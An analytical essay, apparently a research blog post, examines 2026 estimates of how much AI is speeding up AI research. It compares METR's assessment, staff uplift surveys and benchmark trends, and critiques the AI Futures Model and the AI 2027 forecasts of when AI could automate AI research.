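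The estimates differ partly because the methods measure different things. A trial measures how long a given task takes. But people with AI choose different tasks, including many that weren't worth doing before, so a survey about total output can accurately give a higher number. That number overstates the gain in research, because the additional tasks are worth less than the old ones. By Cotra's method, a twelvefold speed-up in individual work would make software progress 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.2 times as fast.

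The groups also differ greatly. The participants in METR's first trial were open-source developers using the tools of early 2025. Its 2026 usage survey covered a wide range of engineers and researchers, who reported an uplift of around 2. The respondents to the Slack polls were employees of a leading AI company assessing its most capable internal model. Some of the rise from a slowdown to a factor of 12 must be real, since the models improved greatly in between.

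Even so, the errors don't all cancel. Estimates from self-reports are probably too high, those from trials of willing volunteers are probably too low, and lines of code have become a worse measure as AI writes more of them. Benchmarks avoid these problems by measuring the product of the research instead of the researchers' speed, but one then has to infer why progress accelerated. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that models already solve nearly everything in them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as well.

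METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, has a similar weakness, but it affects the trend less than the level, and detecting an acceleration depends on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the time horizon to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

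### The forecast of a plateau

Nine months before METR's assessment, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) argued that progress might already be slowing. It fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and placed the point of fastest growth in the past, with a plateau to follow. The fit was meant to show that the same data could support a pattern quite different from exponential growth, and was not presented as a rigorous forecast.

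That criticism of confident extrapolation is fair, but it applies equally to predictions of a plateau. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only 10% slower than it would be with no ceiling, a difference too small to detect in noisy data. One or two new models can therefore greatly change the fitted height of the plateau.

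Later evidence has gone against the plateau. Anthropic's index rose faster in 2026 than before, and Kinniment and colleagues describe rapid improvement as of November. Epoch AI compared several candidate curves on four measures of capability by testing how well each predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. None of this rules out a plateau at a higher level. A plateau will also be harder to recognise as benchmarks saturate, because scores on a nearly solved test flatten whether or not the models have stopped improving.

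### Whether the loop is feeding itself

Ramez Naam objects to benchmarks on different grounds. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives tasks about 33 times as long as those AI completes with 80% reliability inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as at Google. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 could account for only a small part of such a gap. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

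Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so lower performance on them isn't surprising. Slower growth in performance matters more, because it suggests that some of the acceleration on benchmarks doesn't carry over to the work that would drive the feedback loop. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for much the same reason. But AI research includes many well-specified tasks, and faster progress on them is useful even if progress on the rest is slower.

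Evidence from outside the benchmarks, such as revenue, can mislead too. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. The combined growth rate rose largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a bigger part of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year.

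A more basic problem is that a doubled pace doesn't establish a self-reinforcing loop. If better AI keeps making research faster, the pace should keep rising. METR's 1.9 is a ratio of two average rates, so it would be the same whether progress was still accelerating in October or had settled at a higher constant speed. Cotra points out that if the acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

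The self-reports give a rough idea of how demanding that condition is. The uplift that staff reported rose from 4 to 12 between March and October 2026. Over those seven months, software progressing at three times its usual speed would end up 3.6 times better than on the old trend. With β = 0.5 and equal weights for labour and experiments, labour would also have to rise 3.6-fold to maintain that speed. With β = 0.42, which corresponds to r = 1.2, it would have to rise 2.9-fold. So even if the reports are accurate, tripling the uplift in seven months would be about enough to keep progress at twice its old pace, with little or nothing left to accelerate it further.

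## The AI Futures Model and its revised forecasts

METR's assessment also tested the growth model of the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The group forecasts how much AI will speed up AI progress at each date. In August 2026, even its most aggressive forecast put the chance of the speed-up that METR's figures implied for November below 4%. Days after METR published its assessment, the group concluded that AI would probably be able to take over AI research completely in 2027.

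The group's AI Futures Model starts well before full automation and lets the company's computing power keep growing, unlike Davidson and Houlden's simulation. It also treats writing code and deciding what to try as separate skills.

### Coding, taste and computing power

In the model, which the group introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), software efficiency S follows Jones's law, with research effort split into two factors:

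dS/dt = S^(1−β) · T · X

X is how fast the company completes experiments. T is "research taste", the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. If taste doubles, each experiment is worth twice as much.

X combines coding labour and experimental compute in the CES formula, which takes the square root of labour and raises compute to the power 0.65 to allow for diminishing returns to each. The median ρ is −0.155, within the range Davidson favours.

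A median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1, and a one-in-a-thousand researcher has 3.7. AI's taste rises on this scale by a fixed number of human standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The company replaces each researcher whose taste AI exceeds, and its overall taste is the average across the remaining people and the AI. Better software therefore improves both AI's coding and its taste, which in turn improve software.

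The model forecasts five milestones:

- **Automated coder (AC):** AI can replace the company's entire coding staff.
- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** AI's taste matches the best human researcher's, and human researchers become obsolete.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR):** AI is ahead of the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median one.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
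- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** AI is ahead of the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between them and the median professional.

If AI has replaced the researchers, only its taste keeps improving, and T is proportional to S^m, then the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β). Here m takes the place of λ in the basic equation, and progress accelerates if m is above β. With the December 2025 parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, each doubling of research effort takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, which corresponds to m/β of about 0.8, the counterpart of r = 0.8. Progress accelerates in 38% of the simulations, compared with a little under 60% in Davidson and Houlden's.

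However, new chips can keep a weak feedback loop going. In 43% of the simulations, AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence within three years, and in 26% it takes less than one year.

### Where the model levels off

The model has no single software ceiling. Several separate limits slow progress at different stages:

| Quantity | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coding tasks AI can do | An S-curve that levels off at 105% | If it levelled off at 100%, people would always be better at something |
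| Gain from automating some coding tasks | ρ of −2 between tasks | The remaining tasks become weak links |
| Gain from faster coding | Research 2 to 201 times as fast with unlimited coding labour (90% interval) | Experiments still need chips |
| Research taste | Exponential in the human range, slower beyond it | Intelligence has limits |
| Software efficiency | Diminishing returns through β, with no separate ceiling in the equation | Ideas get harder to find |
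| Speed of the loop | Software gains need a training run to take effect (added in August 2026) | Companies have to retrain their models |

A share of 105% is impossible, but it ensures the curve crosses 100% at some finite level of capability. Whether the curve crosses 100% matters much less than it might seem, however. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a deliberately conservative alternative in which AI never quite automates everything. Its median forecast is still more than 99% automation in late 2032, and in most runs AI becomes three to seven orders of magnitude more efficient by 2035.

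Even when AI automates much of coding, the tasks it can't do limit the gains. With ρ at −2, AI that does half of all coding tasks with unlimited labour can make coding at most 2.8 times as productive, and AI that does 90% of them at most 32 times. The shortage of chips further limits how much this speeds up research. If unlimited coding labour would make research 20 times as fast (the midpoint of the model's range on a logarithmic scale), making coding 32 times as productive would make research only about 3 times as fast. A much larger speed-up has to come from research taste.

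The limit on taste matters later, and the group says it usually has little effect on the time to superintelligence. But the model relies heavily on the assumption that the human scale of taste continues beyond the best humans. A superintelligent AI researcher is three times as far above the median as the best human, so its taste is 3.7³, or about 50, times the median. In a survey of 12 people, the group found that each standard deviation added about as much taste between good and top researchers as it did lower down, but no survey can test whether this holds nine standard deviations above the median.

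### The method behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used a cruder method. It estimated how long the current human workforce would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divided that time by how much AI was expected to speed up research. For example, if people would need four years for a step, and the speed-up rises exponentially from 5 to 25 as the work advances, the step takes a little under five months.

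Once someone had chosen the times and the speed-ups, there was little left to calculate. The group inferred the parameter for diminishing returns, which it also called r, from its own estimate of how long the first step would take. With the median parameters, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

A companion model forecast when the first of those milestones, a superhuman coder, would arrive. In the main published criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a physicist who writes as titotal argued that this model had neither a strong conceptual justification nor validation against existing data. Titotal refused to offer another forecast, saying it would only encourage overconfidence, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group answered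 that it had never asked people to trust the model completely and that it also used other evidence.

That is a better answer to the charge of overconfidence than to the charge that the model was badly built. The group later found that the companion model had assumed software progress doesn't get harder, so doubling the speed of research would double the growth rate forever. The model also left out experimental compute, and a bug made it overestimate how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived. In December 2025, the replacement model moved the median-parameter date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting AI to help less along the way.

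### From task lengths to coding speed

The first version of the AI Futures Model set the requirement for an automated coder by extending METR's time horizon to very long tasks. METR (2026) pointed out that the result is highly sensitive to how much faster than exponentially the time horizon grows, and that there is little data on this. Assuming plain exponential growth would have moved the automated coder forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, from 2029 to 2034.

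*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Time horizons had been growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo had also cut the required task length from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the August revision, gives most weight to a different quantity, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. In the simplest version, the excess of this factor over one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI had made coders twice as fast, that this excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

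The group also tried extrapolating time horizons and revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date and became slightly more confident. But Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have biased such choices.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. By August, the group's estimate had risen to 70–90%.

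### How METR's figures became 1.7

METR judged that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This number comes from attributing 80% of the speed-up to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74, while the earlier figure of 1.8 comes from attributing 80% of the added speed to AI. At the ends of METR's range for the overall speed-up, 1.3 and 3, the logarithmic calculation gives factors of 1.2 and 2.4 for AI.

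A speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but other measures are still far behind it. Naam calculates that the scenario implies tasks more than 100 times as long as those that AI completes with 80% reliability inside OpenAI and Google.

To update the forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded every simulated path that didn't match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. Few paths can have remained, since fewer than 4% reached that speed-up even with Kokotajlo's parameters. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining paths was February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029.

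The group compared this with several simpler forecasts:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only paths matching 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 |
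| Labour uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

The straight line for taste assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. The date is July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters.

Each point on the index has recently multiplied the software speed-up by more than the point before, and the third method assumes that this factor will keep rising linearly. The method gives December 2027 if one accepts the staff's own reports of their uplift, and July 2027 if AI contributed nothing a year ago and the whole speed-up has come since.

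The fourth method extrapolates from a graph Anthropic published showing how much of its research is done by AI. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from the same data and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that software progress can accelerate on fixed compute, which is much of what is in dispute. The last method gives the latest date even though it relies on the most generous data. If reported uplift kept tripling every seven months, as it did between March and October, it would rise from 12 to about 280 by mid-2028.

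Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they are far from independent, because several use Anthropic's reports about itself or METR's analysis of those reports. In their overall judgement, all the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small changes in the acceleration change the date dramatically.

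### Why the model was too slow

Lifland and colleagues considered wrong parameters and wrong equations as possible explanations, but couldn't reach strong conclusions. One of their top candidates concerns coding when AI is close to automating all of it. The model's weak links matter most at this stage because they limit the gains until AI can do nearly every task.

The December 2025 revision may also have overcorrected. *AI 2027* had assumed that AI halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If the superhuman coder makes progress five times as fast, AI at the halfway point makes it 2.2 times as fast. The newer model predicted a much smaller speed-up at that point, which was one of the main reasons for its later dates. If METR is right, the older assumption was more accurate, even though the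 older model had a bug and left out diminishing returns.

Brendan Halstead had warned in August that the model's data on computing power and staff were rough and out of date, and that pretraining might produce above-trend progress in 2026. Such progress could explain faster progress overall, but not the part due to AI.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that better AI adds much more research labour than he had thought. The evidence is weaker for another link in the feedback loop, that labour can speed up research without more chips. A doubling of the pace rules out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck, since by his account only labour growth had accelerated, but a bottleneck could still appear later. He therefore updates strongly towards early automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

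His argument depends on compute having stayed on trend, which Tadepalli (2026) doubts in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without help from AI.

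Tadepalli also thinks the reported labour uplift is far too high. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's compute to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply frontier AI makes researchers 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. These estimates leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, because the question compared frontier AI with that model rather than with no AI.

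It is uncertain how much overall progress speeds up when researchers work faster. In July, METR (2026) guessed that progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Tadepalli estimates that researchers who are seven times as fast would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

Tadepalli thinks the true effect of AI is somewhat higher than the OpenAI survey implies. But a doubling of experimental compute, combined with the survey's figure, would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, which matches METR's estimate for models from all developers. On that reading, the AI Futures Model didn't fail its test, because AI itself sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.1. Data on the growth of Anthropic's experimental compute could settle the disagreement, but outsiders don't have it.

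### What filtering on one measurement can do

Filtering has one advantage over drawing a line through recent data: the model connects quantities that a trend line treats separately, so observing one gives information about the others. If software normally supplies half of overall progress, AI has to make software progress about 2.4 times as fast to speed up the total 1.7 times. With the illustrative numbers above, faster coding alone could achieve this only if coding were already about 15 times faster. Most surviving paths instead have AI with good research taste. In the median path, AI already matched a median researcher in September 2026.

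Some independent evidence supports this. P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, found in preliminary results that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans, though only on tasks whose answers can be verified.

However, the filter treats 1.7 as exact. To reach even odds that the speed-up was at least 1.7, someone who trusted the August model's 4% would need evidence 24 times as likely if the speed-up was that large as if it wasn't. METR's judgement is much weaker evidence than that. If its range of 1.3 to 3 is treated as an 80% to 95% interval on a logarithmic scale, it favours a true overall speed-up of 2 over one of 1.3 by a factor of only about two to seven. That would raise the 4% to roughly 9% to 22%.

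Nobody has to trust the August model that much, and a surprising measurement is a good reason to trust it less. But the February date comes from the same model. If the measurement shows that the model's equations are wrong, the surviving paths are just the rare cases in which those equations happened to give the right number for November.

Some of the connections the filter relies on are also assumptions. In the December 2025 version, 17% of all simulations had an acceleration at least as strong as in *AI 2027*. The share rose to 35% among simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, partly because the group had specified that fast progress in coding tends to go with fast progress in taste. That assumption is plausible, but METR's measurement doesn't test it.

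A single measurement also doesn't show how fast the speed-up is changing. When Lifland and colleagues additionally required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is already fast, since the excess over one doubles about every 3.3 months. But the paths that matched only the November figure had typically been rising even more steeply, so they predicted too large a speed-up for the following months.

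Other observations could also serve as filters. For example, AI could do little important research on its own in October, which is hard to reconcile with a superhuman AI researcher by February. A forecast that took this into account would probably be closer to the simple extrapolations. The forecasters' own expectation of sometime in 2027 is easier to defend than the filtered median.

A model that gets current conditions wrong can still be useful for forecasting if its equations are right and only its starting point is wrong. Weather forecasters routinely reset their models to match new observations but keep the equations, which they know are good because they have tested them in many thousands of forecasts. The AI Futures Model has had one clear test of this kind, and the result doesn't show whether the starting point or the equations were wrong.

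The next test of the model should come soon, because a path that reaches a superhuman AI researcher in early 2027 requires the speed-up to keep rising quickly through the winter. A second assessment in the spring that again put the speed-up at about 1.7 would contradict most of the surviving paths. A figure of 3 or more would be the first good evidence that the model describes the acceleration correctly.

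Neither result would test the last step of the forecast, from superhuman AI research to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The group calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. As Tadepalli points out, METR measured only the automation of AI research, so people who expect a shortage of data from other kinds of work to hold AI back have no reason to change their minds. The forecasters have to rely on the model's assumptions about that step for the 35% to 65% chance of such AI before 2028.
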